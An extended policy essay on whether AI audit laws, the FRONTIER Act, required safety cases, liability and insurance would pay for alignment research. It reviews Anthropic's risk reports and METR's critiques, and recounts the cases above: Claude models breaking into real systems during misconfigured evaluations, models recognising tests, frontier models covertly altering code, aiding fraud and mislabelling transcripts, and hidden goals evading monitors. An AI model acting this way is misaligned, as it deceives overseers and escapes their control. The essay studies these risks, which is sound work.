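There are some arguments for Anthropic's approach. Registration could begin sooner than licensing, and a small research group could enter the market without an official's approval. A court would make it harder for a government to shut down a company for political reasons. But an earlier start and easier entry matter little if the evaluators who enter compete mainly on price.

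Anthropic's draft would also override state laws on public disclosure, third-party evaluation and incident reporting. Anthropic has since told lawmakers that it will rewrite its wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough". Stanciuc does not report a similar promise about licences.

### Where Congress stands

The FRONTIER Act followed a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) describes its bipartisan draft, released on June 4, which combined twice-yearly audits with a three-year freeze on state laws about AI development. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours.

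Obernolte and his colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act as H.R. 9925 on July 23. It has not become law. By September 17, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). On November 19, Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. The details of the audits and licences could therefore change. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027 has to start again.

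If Congress passes a version of the bill, it might reduce demand for audits at first. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the sponsors' summary of the July version lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 among the state laws the bill would displace. If the bill passed in June 2027, developers would have until June 2028 to hire a compliance auditor, five months later than in Illinois. The IVO assessments would start later still, because the government would have up to 180 days to write the licensing rules, and the assessments would become mandatory at least a year after the first licence.

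An auditor deciding today whether to hire staff for 2028 therefore doesn't know which law will apply. The scrubber vendors of the 1980s faced the same problem when they prepared for a law that Congress never passed.

### How many buyers?

Four to ten companies will probably have to buy the Illinois audit. Tech Times names OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind as the companies subject to audits under the June draft in Congress. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon each have more than $500 million in revenue, so the Illinois law would also cover them if they have trained a model above the computing threshold. A few foreign companies might also qualify. The number is uncertain because developers rarely publish how much computing power they use.

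The FRONTIER Act would create a similar number of buyers. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that Representative Scott Franklin, one of the act's sponsors, said it focuses on a "handful of companies". The same four to seven American companies could qualify as very large developers. The lower tier might add several younger firms that have spent $1 billion on AI but earn much less than $500 million a year.

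In Illinois, this comes to between four and ten audits a year. A developer that cared only about the fine would pay at most $3 million for an audit, so the fines alone could support a market of no more than $30 million a year. Actual spending could be higher, because companies have other reasons to obey the law. But $30 million, most of which would pay for checking records, is less than a fifth of the $160 million that Coefficient Giving approved for Resolution.

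The FRONTIER Act would require at least eight to 14 IVO reports a year, in addition to the compliance audits. The frequency of assessments affects how quickly suppliers recover their costs. In the earlier example of a $30 million research method, the supplier broke even only if all five developers bought it twice. If each developer needed two assessments a year, and every assessment used the method, a single supplier serving the whole market would break even in the first year. If three suppliers each developed their own method and shared the sales equally, each would need three years.

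More laws would not necessarily mean more sales. Illinois plans to let developers comply by following a federal law with equivalent requirements, so one audit could satisfy both governments. Laws with different requirements would create more work for auditors, but much of it would be repetition.

### Models below the threshold

All the American laws and the FRONTIER Act use the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. But computing power is only a rough guide to what a model can do. A developer with better algorithms can train an equally capable model with fewer operations, so a very capable model could fall below the threshold.

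The developer of a model below the threshold might still have to buy an audit, because training, or starting to train, a single model above the threshold makes a company a frontier developer. But under both SB 315 and the FRONTIER Act, the developer's framework only has to cover its frontier models. If a company trained one model above the threshold and five below it, the compliance auditor could ignore the five, however capable they were. The Secretary of Commerce's emergency power also applies only to frontier models.

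Under both texts, the count includes operations used in fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (further training that rewards good results) as well as in the original training run. A model that used 7 × 10²⁵ operations in the original run and 4 × 10²⁵ in reinforcement learning would total 1.1 × 10²⁶, which is above the threshold. Neither text mentions the operations that a large model uses to generate training data for a smaller one, so a developer might keep a very capable small model below the threshold by doing much of the computation with a large one.

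The threshold will miss more models if algorithms keep improving. Suppose better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given level of capability by two-thirds every year. In two years, a developer could match a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today with about 1.1 × 10²⁵, which is just above the European threshold but far below the American one. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary raise the threshold as technology changes, but not lower it.

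Legislators chose computing power with good reason, because a developer can estimate it before training and so knows in advance whether the law will apply. They could also cover every general-purpose model from a company that spends more than a certain amount on AI, as the FRONTIER Act's spending tests already do in part. This would bring in many harmless small models, but an auditor could set those aside quickly. A threshold based on what a model can do would be more precise, but someone would have to test each model to find out whether the law applied, which would also give evaluators some business.

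## Would required safety cases pay for deeper research?

No American law in force requires developers to show that a model is safe before releasing it. The EU's code of practice comes closer, since signatories must explain why they consider a model's risks acceptable. Under a strict safety-case rule, a developer would have to set out its whole argument that the model is safe. If an important step lacked good evidence, the developer could not release the model until someone produced that evidence. In theory, this is the most direct route from a legal duty to alignment research.

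### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case begins with a broad claim, for example that a coding agent is safe enough to use inside a company for six months. The developer splits this claim into narrower ones until it can support each with evidence, such as a test result or a proof. At every split, the developer has to argue that the narrower claims together establish the broader one. These arguments can fail even when the evidence is sound. A thousand trials without a failure, for instance, support a claim about real use only if the trials resemble real use.

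*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments an AI developer could make into four kinds: that its model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls around the model would prevent one, that the model is trustworthy although it could do harm, or, for far more powerful systems, that credible AI advisers consider it safe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) argues that safety cases could be useful both in companies' own policies and in regulation, and discusses what has to happen before anyone can base decisions on them.

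A safety case depends directly on evidence about alignment only if it argues that the model is trustworthy. A developer can ignore the model's goals if the model is too weak to do serious harm, or if the developer's controls would reliably stop it from doing so. Requiring safety cases would therefore lead developers to pay for alignment research mainly once they could no longer rely on these two cheaper arguments.

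### A safety case for one coding agent

Suppose a developer has to defend the claim that its coding agent will not do serious harm by pursuing unintended goals during six months of use. The agent is capable enough to do such harm, so the developer can't argue from inability. Its case might have six steps:

| Step | Evidence the developer could offer | Is there accepted evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The developer has defined which goals are unintended | A written specification with examples | **No.** Nobody has a definition precise enough to check a model against |
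| 2. The agent behaves well in tests | Thousands of trials | Yes, for failures that testers can count |
| 3. It behaves the same way when it doesn't suspect a test | A comparison of tests it recognised with tests it didn't | **No** |
| 4. It has no hidden goal that the tests failed to trigger | Readings of its internal computations | **No** |
| 5. New situations and further training won't change its goals | Experience with earlier models | **No** |
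| 6. Monitors would catch bad behaviour before it did serious harm | Trials in which testers plant bad behaviour for the monitors to find | Partly, for kinds of behaviour that testers think of |

Anthropic publishes some figures relevant to step 3. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses the company's analysis of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1, readings of the model's internal state linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice the model made. But cheema found little to no estimate of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

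Suppose the developer of the coding agent ran 1,000 trials without a failure and threw out 430 of them for this reason. If the other 570 were representative, they would still support a failure rate below about 0.5%, compared with 0.3% for the full thousand. But an agent may be most suspicious when a task gives it a chance to do something terrible, because such chances are rare in ordinary work. The remaining trials would then be mostly harmless tasks, and would provide little evidence about how often the agent fails on dangerous ones.

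Step 6 has problems too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during evaluations. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the real internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases. The fourth, from January, was in a set of transcripts that Anthropic had missed and discovered only in August, while gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI risks. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The larger scan is reassuring about the number of incidents, but monitoring that detects an incident seven months later can't prevent the harm.

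### How a gap could become an order for research

Under most laws, a regulator that wants to stop a product has to show that it is dangerous. If nobody knows, the product goes on sale. A safety-case rule puts the burden of proof on the developer, so ignorance delays the release and the developer has a reason to pay for knowledge. It gains from research when

(q₁ − q₀) × V > C

where q₀ is the chance that the regulator accepts the present case, q₁ the chance after the research, V the profit from releasing the model, and C the cost of the research. If the release is worth $500 million and research would raise the chance of acceptance from 20% to 60%, the developer should be willing to pay up to $200 million.

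Researchers can also use a detailed safety case to decide what to work on. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, published in 2025 by Buhl, Pfau and colleagues at AISI, considers an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by producing false results. The developer would train the agent through debate, in which another AI system points out flaws in its answers. The argument needs four claims: that the agent has become good at debating, that good debating implies honesty, that the agent stays honest in use, and that its users can tolerate some errors. The paper lists the problems researchers would have to solve to make the argument convincing. One of its authors, Geoffrey Irving, now runs Resolution. AISI identified these problems without any legal requirement for safety cases, but such a requirement could make developers pay for the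 research needed to solve them.

Ajeya Cotra, who works on METR's investigations, thinks much of the discussion about checking safety cases is premature. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she writes that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring the risk. She wants outsiders to investigate the important questions scientifically, by forming hypotheses and looking for evidence for and against them. A developer seeking approval has little reason to commission such work, because it could turn up evidence against the model. By the formula above, a misleading result that raised q₁ to 60% would be worth as much to the developer as a true one.

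### What METR made of Anthropic's argument

Anthropic has written documents much like safety cases, though no law required it to. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) described the first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, as practice for possible future duties under the company's own policy, and found "very low, but not fully negligible" risk. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on unredacted drafts, written answers and interviews with staff.

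Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, is much more ambitious. Its section on misalignment covers the models in use on July 15, including one that Anthropic kept for internal use. The company considers eight ways in which a model could contribute to a catastrophe, such as sabotaging safety research, planting flaws in code to help future models, or copying itself to outside computers. It then divides the main risk into three parts and estimates each as a product:

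R = Σₖ pₖ × hₖ × uₖ

Here k is one of three kinds of misalignment: the kind Anthropic already knows about, unknown misalignment that would appear in many situations, and unknown misalignment that would appear only in narrow ones. For each kind, p is the probability that it exists, h is the harm expected if it does, and u is the share of that harm that safeguards would not prevent.

Anthropic supports its estimates with eight main claims. The most important is the first, that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to plan or act against their developer without leaving signs that monitoring would detect. As evidence, Anthropic cites tests in which its models were bad at reasoning without writing their thoughts down and at disguising their actions. It also cites experience with earlier models, experiments with models it deliberately trained to misbehave,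 its alignment assessments, and its monitoring of internal use. It concluded that the risk was low.

In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz goes through these claims one by one and accepts several, but he calls the formula an accounting identity, meaning that it is true by definition. Nobody knows how to measure the quantities in it. Mowshowitz also doubts that Anthropic would notice serious misalignment, because it took so long to notice that its models had internet access.

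The estimates also share the assumption that the model can't hide what it is doing. If a developer puts the chance of hidden misalignment at 1% and the chance that safeguards fail at 1%, the combined risk is one in 10,000. But if there is a 5% chance that the model can hide what it is doing, and both figures are really 50% in that case, the combined risk is about 1.3%, more than 100 times as high. Butler and Finelli found the same weakness in flight software, where separately written programs failed together. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if the first one did.

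In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* of October 20, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave their best guess that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

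METR had raised similar doubts before. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and disagreed mainly about how well the alignment assessment could detect problems in a model that might recognise when it was being tested. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 could not automate research and development. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that METR considered too small and crude to show much, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR again agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate to establish it.

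### What would a regulator have done?

Whether required safety cases would pay for deeper research depends on what the regulator must decide. METR's October review supports letting Anthropic continue if the regulator must decide whether the risk is low, but it supports a refusal if the regulator must decide whether Anthropic has shown that the risk is low. Anthropic would have had to buy better evidence only under the second rule. Under the FRONTIER Act, weak evidence alone would not stop a release.

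A regulator could also have accepted the case on the narrower grounds that these models were too weak to cause a catastrophe, and let the approval lapse once a model passed some capability threshold. This seems the most sensible response to METR's finding, but it depends on somebody noticing when a model passes the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

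A regulator that had to decide before release would have had more trouble with timing. METR published its October review 97 days after the date Anthropic's report covered. In May, METR had agreed with Anthropic partly because of evidence that appeared after Opus 4.6 came out, including the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. METR's review of sabotage risk had also relied partly on the model's public use. No such record exists before release, so a regulator would need stronger evidence from the developer to be as confident.

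Legal powers would at least have helped with access to data. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, called their review "relatively lightweight", and needed the company's permission to publish, although Anthropic redacted nothing. METR got much more data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. A regulator could demand the data and decide what to publish. It would still have to protect trade secrets, so outside scientists might be unable to check its reasoning.

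### Offshore oil after Piper Alpha

Britain's offshore oil industry has worked under a safety-case rule for more than 30 years. On July 6, 1988, workers on the North Sea platform Piper Alpha started a pump without knowing that its safety valve was missing. Gas escaped and exploded, and 167 people died. Lord Cullen led the public inquiry and recommended in 1990 that operators submit safety cases. Under regulations from 1992, an operator could run a platform only if the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) had accepted its case.

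Operators had to consider whether the crew's refuge would survive a fire or an explosion. Engineers had models that predicted the pressure of a gas explosion, but little full-scale data to check them against. To fill this gap in the safety argument, oil companies and the HSE jointly paid for experiments in the 1990s, including gas explosions in a full-size platform module. The pressures were often much higher than expected, which showed that the older evidence was too optimistic.

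The researchers could ignite the gas and read the gauges, but no comparable measurement exists for steps 3 to 5 of the coding agent's case. The closest substitute is to train a model to have a hidden goal and then test whether researchers' methods find it. But nobody knows how closely such a model resembles one that acquired its goal by accident.

Since Piper Alpha, Britain has had no platform disaster on the same scale. The safety-case rule may be part of the reason, but operators also improved their platforms straight after the accident, before the rule took effect. An accepted safety case also doesn't guarantee good practice. When the HSE inspected nearly 100 offshore installations between 2004 and 2007, it found widespread weaknesses in the maintenance of safety-critical equipment.

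### The Nimrod safety case

The worst known failure of a safety case involved the Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft. In September 2006, one caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had completed the fleet's safety case for the Ministry of Defence the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

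The people involved assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and they treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, and the ministry did not realise how much work remained. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, endorsed the work without checking it properly. The engineers had considered the risk of fire in the part of the aircraft where the fire probably started, but had misjudged it. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have exposed the dangerous design.

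The ministry was a paying customer, but it learned almost nothing from the document it bought. The engineers could have found the fault with an inspection and existing methods, without new science. AI regulators should also worry about the reasoning from past experience. Anthropic argues that its experience with earlier models makes severe misalignment in the new ones unlikely. This is reasonable as one piece of evidence, but Anthropic has far less experience than 30 years of flights, and every new model differs from the last.

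### Leveson's criticism

Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies accidents, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that the method itself is flawed, because people whose job is to show that a system is safe will tend to find evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. She wanted engineers to ask instead how the system could cause an accident, early enough to change the design. She also complained that there was little evidence, beyond opinion, that safety cases make systems safer.

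Haddon-Cave blamed the way people had used the Nimrod safety case more than the idea of safety cases. He recommended that the ministry keep them but make them much shorter and rename them "risk cases". Bloomfield and Rushby, in *Assurance 2.0* (2020), ask safety-case writers to search for "defeaters", reasons the argument might be wrong, and to answer each one. Clymer and colleagues suggest that regulators read a case against the model alongside the safety case.

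A separate team arguing against the model seems the best of these remedies, because Leveson argues that authors are bad at doubting their own work. It would also create a customer for research that finds problems. Such a team could use work like that of Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, who, in simulations of high-stakes work, found frontier models covertly changing code, helping users commit fraud, and mislabelling transcripts to influence later results. They did the research through an Anthropic fellowship programme, so at least one developer already supports some research of this kind. Still, none of the replies provides the evidence that Leveson found missing, and the offshore record can't settle the question because so much changed at once.

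### When nobody can supply the proof

Suppose a regulator rejects the coding agent's safety case because no accepted evidence supports steps 3 to 5. The developer could spend $5 million on a monitoring tool that might raise the chance of acceptance from 20% to 50% within three months. It could instead fund deeper research, such as a $50 million programme on how training forms goals, but that would take five years, and the present model would be obsolete by then. The developer would therefore buy the tool for this release.

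The programme can still be worthwhile for later models. Suppose the developer expects to release one model a year, each worth $500 million, in the five years after the programme ends. If the research succeeds, the chance of acceptance rises from 50% to 90%, which is worth $200 million a year, or $1 billion in total. Even with a one-in-ten chance of success, the programme is worth $100 million, twice its cost. But if the developer sees only a one-in-five chance that the regulator will still be this strict, the value drops to $20 million and the developer won't pay. This calculation ignores interest and the possibility that competitors will do the research instead. A strict rule can therefore lead developers to fund deep alignment research, but only if they expect it to stay strict for about a decade.

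There are good reasons to expect the standard to fall. Congress relaxed the emissions limits of the 1970s when carmakers said they could not meet them, and AI companies have already loosened their own promises. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports Nathan Calvin's complaint that the third version of Anthropic's safety policy dropped its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, argues that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety. A law that bound all of them would remove some of that pressure, but governments also worry about falling behind other countries.

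Blocking releases for years therefore seems unlikely unless several governments agree to it or a serious accident changes the politics. Short delays are more realistic. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some of their training to improve safety after this year's incidents. A few months is enough to fix a misconfigured test or build a better monitor, but not to develop a theory of how models acquire goals.

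Research is most likely to get funded if the regulator grants temporary approval with conditions. The regulator could let the developer use the agent inside the company for six months, on the grounds that the monitors work well enough for that, and require the developer to pay outside researchers to work on step 3 in the meantime. The conditions would need deadlines and a real prospect that the developer loses approval if it misses them. Otherwise the regulator could renew the approval every six months while the same steps stayed empty, as the Nimrods kept flying with most of their listed hazards unresolved.

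## Could liability and insurance create the customers instead?

A safety-case rule needs a regulator who can judge the evidence before a model is released. Under liability, the developer decides when a model is safe enough, and a court makes the developer pay if the model does harm. Liability appeals to politicians who dislike new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, argue that existing liability law would work better than new regulation (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*).

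### Negligence and strict liability

A victim suing for negligence has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care, while strict liability makes the developer pay for the harm its system causes even if it was careful. American courts already apply strict liability to activities such as blasting with dynamite.

The earlier example was a $5 million research project that cuts the chance of a $1 billion failure by one percentage point. Under strict liability, the developer has to pay for all the harm, so the project saves it $10 million in expected damages and is worth buying. Under negligence, a developer that already takes every precaution customary in the industry will probably win in court, so the project saves it almost nothing.

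Courts can find a company negligent even when it follows its industry's usual practice. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, an American court held a tug company liable for not carrying working radios, although few tugs had them. But radios were already on sale, and a court is much less likely to find an AI developer negligent for failing to invent a way to detect hidden goals in its models. Negligence law can therefore spread existing methods, but only strict liability gives developers much reason to pay for new ones.

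Liability for negligence can even give companies a reason not to look for problems. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, describes cases in which insurers' lawyers stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the hacked company, because the findings could be evidence of negligence. A developer could avoid experiments on its own models for the same reason.

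Neither rule stops competitors from copying the research. A post from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) that is otherwise optimistic about liability makes this point about alignment research. If a $30 million method would save each of five developers $10 million in damages, none will pay for it alone.

### Weil's punitive damages

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes so large that nobody could compensate the victims. A developer that will never have to pay for such a disaster has no financial reason to prevent it. Weil would have courts make developers pay for that risk before a catastrophe happens, by awarding punitive damages (damages beyond the victim's loss) in smaller cases.

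For example, a model might have a 50% chance of causing a $100 million accident and a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe. The catastrophe accounts for $1 billion of expected harm, but the developer expects to pay only for the accident, which comes to $50 million. If a court added $2 billion in punitive damages after the accident, the developer would expect to pay another $1 billion. In simplified form,

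punitive damages = e × U / q

where U is the expected harm that nobody could compensate, q is the chance of the smaller accident, and e measures how far preventing the accident also prevents the catastrophe. If a 10% cut in the risk of the accident brings a 10% cut in the risk of the catastrophe, e is 1. If it brings only a 2.5% cut, e is 0.25 and the award falls to $500 million.

The factor e addresses an obvious way to game the rule. Weil acknowledges that developers might eliminate the "warning shots" that get them sued without doing much to reduce catastrophic risk. For example, a developer could train its agents not to break into other companies' computers during tests, without changing whatever made them willing to do so. Weil therefore wants the formula to heavily weight the connection between the two risks.

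Someone would have to estimate U and e, which could create customers for alignment research. Ammann notes in *Post series on Liability Law for reducing Existential Risk* that Weil has written about how technical safety researchers could help courts make these estimates. A developer facing a $2 billion award would gladly spend $50 million on evidence that its model was less dangerous. But the developer and the victim's lawyers would each want evidence that favoured their own side. If one side's expert put the chance of catastrophe at one in 10,000 and the other's at one in a million, the award would be either $2 billion or $20 million, and a jury would have little basis for choosing between them.

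Current American law is a long way from this. Weil's *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* identifies two main gaps: victims have to prove negligence, and the law greatly limits punitive damages. The Supreme Court has indicated that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional, and the award in the example is 20 times the compensation. Weil was still calling for changes this October in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*.

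### What a court can collect

A court cannot collect more than a company has, so a developer with $20 billion that causes $2 trillion of harm would pay for at most 1% of it. Research that cut the chance of this disaster by a tenth of a percentage point would be worth $2 billion to society but only $20 million to the developer. The threat of liability is also weakest for the companies with the least to lose, so a start-up would have less reason than Google to be careful with the same dangerous model. Punitive damages help with catastrophes that could never reach a court, but a large enough award would also bankrupt the start-up.

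Victims also have to prove what caused the harm, even under strict liability. Both the developer and the customer shape what an agent does, and Eastland reports few precedents for dividing the blame. In July's breach of Hugging Face, the cause was unusually clear because OpenAI acknowledged that its models were responsible. Even so, CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) reports that OpenAI had not agreed to Hugging Face's request for $100 million of computing power for community defences. Someone harmed by an agent whose owner stays silent might never learn which model caused the harm.

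Business customers face another obstacle. OpenAI's standard contract limits the company's liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and Anthropic's terms are similar.

Courts are slow as well. The drug company Merck and its insurers fought over roughly $1.4 billion of losses from the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack until they settled in January 2024, six and a half years after the attack. A developer that discounts future costs at 15% a year would treat a $1 billion judgment that far off as a cost of about $400 million today. By the time it had to pay, it would also have replaced the model that caused the harm several times.

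### Why an insurer might pay for research

Insurance makes the developer pay some of that distant cost now, through a yearly premium. An insurer that can tell safe models from dangerous ones can charge less for the safe ones, which gives developers a reason to buy research and the insurer a reason to buy better measurement. But a company that doesn't have to pay for harm has little to insure, and LawAI's comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) warn that insurance probably won't create these incentives without liability.

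An insurer can also solve part of the copying problem. In the earlier example, no single developer would buy the $30 million method, but an insurer that covered all five would save $50 million in claims. Trout compares this to a fire insurer that covers a whole neighbourhood and gains when one fireproof house protects the houses next to it. But rival insurers could still copy the method, and competition would then force them to pass the savings on to developers as lower premiums. To solve this, Trout proposes a mutual, a nonprofit insurer that the AI companies would own together.

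Insurance could instead make developers less careful, depending on how well insurers check them. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who wrote *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), have also studied cyber insurance. According to CSIS, they found that insurers competed on price and breadth of coverage, asked for little security, and may have helped finance ransomware by reimbursing ransoms. Trout replies that cyber insurers have recently improved, and that they now scan clients' systems continuously and require measures such as multi-factor authentication. Those measures already existed, though, so this is evidence that insurers can spread known methods.

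### Boilers and reactors

Steam boilers, which often exploded in nineteenth-century America, are the most encouraging precedent. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, which began business in 1866, sent engineers to examine boilers before it insured them and at intervals afterwards. It studied why boilers failed and published advice on how to build and run them. An inspection that prevented an explosion saved the company a claim, so the insurer was the paying customer for safety knowledge.

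Boiler safety took rules as well as insurance. In 1905 a boiler explosion destroyed a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. The state then wrote boiler rules, and in 1914 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers adopted a national code. Boilers were also much easier to insure than AI. An explosion usually wrecked the owner's own property, so owners wanted cover even without the threat of a lawsuit. Explosions were common enough for insurers to estimate how often they happened, and inspectors could find corrosion. Insurers can also count an AI agent's small failures, but they have no equivalent inspection for hidden goals.

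Nuclear power is closer to the catastrophic case. Private insurers would not cover reactors fully, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. It originally capped liability for an accident at $560 million, with $60 million from private insurers and the rest from the government. Today each site carries about $500 million of private insurance, and if an accident costs more, all reactor operators contribute to a pool of roughly $16 billion. Each operator therefore has some financial interest in the safety of the others.

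The nuclear insurers seem to have judged the risk well. Trout reports that they estimated one serious incident in every 400 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year), when the latest government report put it at one in 20,000. The insurers' figure turned out to be about right. They also inspect plants and model accidents, and Trout gives them much of the credit for cutting critical safety incidents more than tenfold. He works for an AI insurer, though he did this research before he joined. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed and inspected the same reactors, so we can't tell from the fall in incidents how much the insurers contributed. Government also paid for most of the basic research on reactor safety.

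The cap weakens the incentive to prevent the worst accidents. If an accident cost $200 billion, the operators and their insurers would pay about 8% of it. A similar cap for AI would make insurance available, but developers and insurers would gain very little from research on preventing the worst disasters.

### Insurers are mostly leaving

Specialist insurers now sell several AI insurance products. Since 2018, Munich Re has offered one that pays out if a system's error rate exceeds an agreed level. Armilla covers up to $25 million of losses from failures such as invented facts. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), Trout's employer, covers up to $50 million and requires clients to meet its own standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, with outside evaluations every quarter. AIUC is therefore already making companies buy tests to get insurance, as the theory predicts. One of its clients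 is the audio AI company ElevenLabs.

Large insurers, by contrast, are trying to exclude AI from their policies. CSIS reports that more than 60 insurers filed to do so in 2026, and that state regulators approved over 80% of such requests. Standard wording for these exclusions became available in January. One insurer, W.R. Berkley, proposed to refuse any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Insurers can't see how their clients use AI, and they fear that one faulty model could cause thousands of claims at once. CSIS argues that licensing independent verification organizations (IVOs) would remedy this. Fathom, which developed the idea, sponsored the research, but the insurers' own surveys support CSIS's account of their concerns.

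Frontier developers can buy very little insurance. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million in coverage for AI risks, and Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement out of its own funds. Both have reportedly considered setting up a captive, a subsidiary that insures its parent. A captive has little independence and covers only one developer, so it would have no more reason to fund shared research than the developer itself.

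CSIS and Trout describe insurers that pay for evaluations and standards, but neither describes one that funds alignment research. Coverage limits help explain why. If an insurer can lose at most $50 million on a client, cutting the chance of a full payout by one percentage point saves it $500,000 on average. It would need 60 such clients to recover the cost of a $30 million method in a year. Its clients also mostly want to know an error rate, as police forces did when they tested facial recognition.

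Governments could enlarge the market by requiring insurance. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has called for this, modeled on the insurance required of nuclear plants. Weil's framework, presented at Harvard College (2026), includes insurance requirements that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities. A developer that wanted to release a more dangerous model would first have to persuade an insurer to risk its own money. But if no insurer would sell the coverage, the requirement would amount to a ban, and the government would face pressure to relax it.

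### The law in Europe and the United States

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from December 9, 2026, treats software and AI systems as products. A person injured by a defective one can claim compensation without proving negligence. But a producer can usually escape liability if the scientific knowledge of the time was not enough for anyone to discover the defect. Misalignment that no existing method can detect might qualify for this defence. Publishing a detection method would remove the defence, so developers would have a reason not to fund research into one.

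The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. It would have helped victims who had to prove negligence by letting courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the harm.

In the United States, Congress had several liability proposals before it this autumn:

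- Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a bill that would make developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking, with criminal as well as civil penalties, according to Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. Hawley's plan was to hold developers liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment (Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026).
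- Representative Lori Trahan released a draft, the CLAIM Act, that would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, as Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.
- Senate negotiators discussed a duty to design models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, along with a government power to block unsafe releases. They had published no text when Stan (2026) described the talks in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

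Hawley's plan would probably do the least for research. Recklessness usually means ignoring a known, serious risk, which is harder to prove than negligence. A developer that never investigated a risk might therefore be harder to hold liable than one that did. A duty of care would reward new research only if courts interpreted it as requiring more than the industry already does. At Hawley's hearing, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, urged Congress to adopt strict liability, which would avoid both problems. The politics may change in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers. They are preparing bills on testing and liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026).

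### Protection for certified developers

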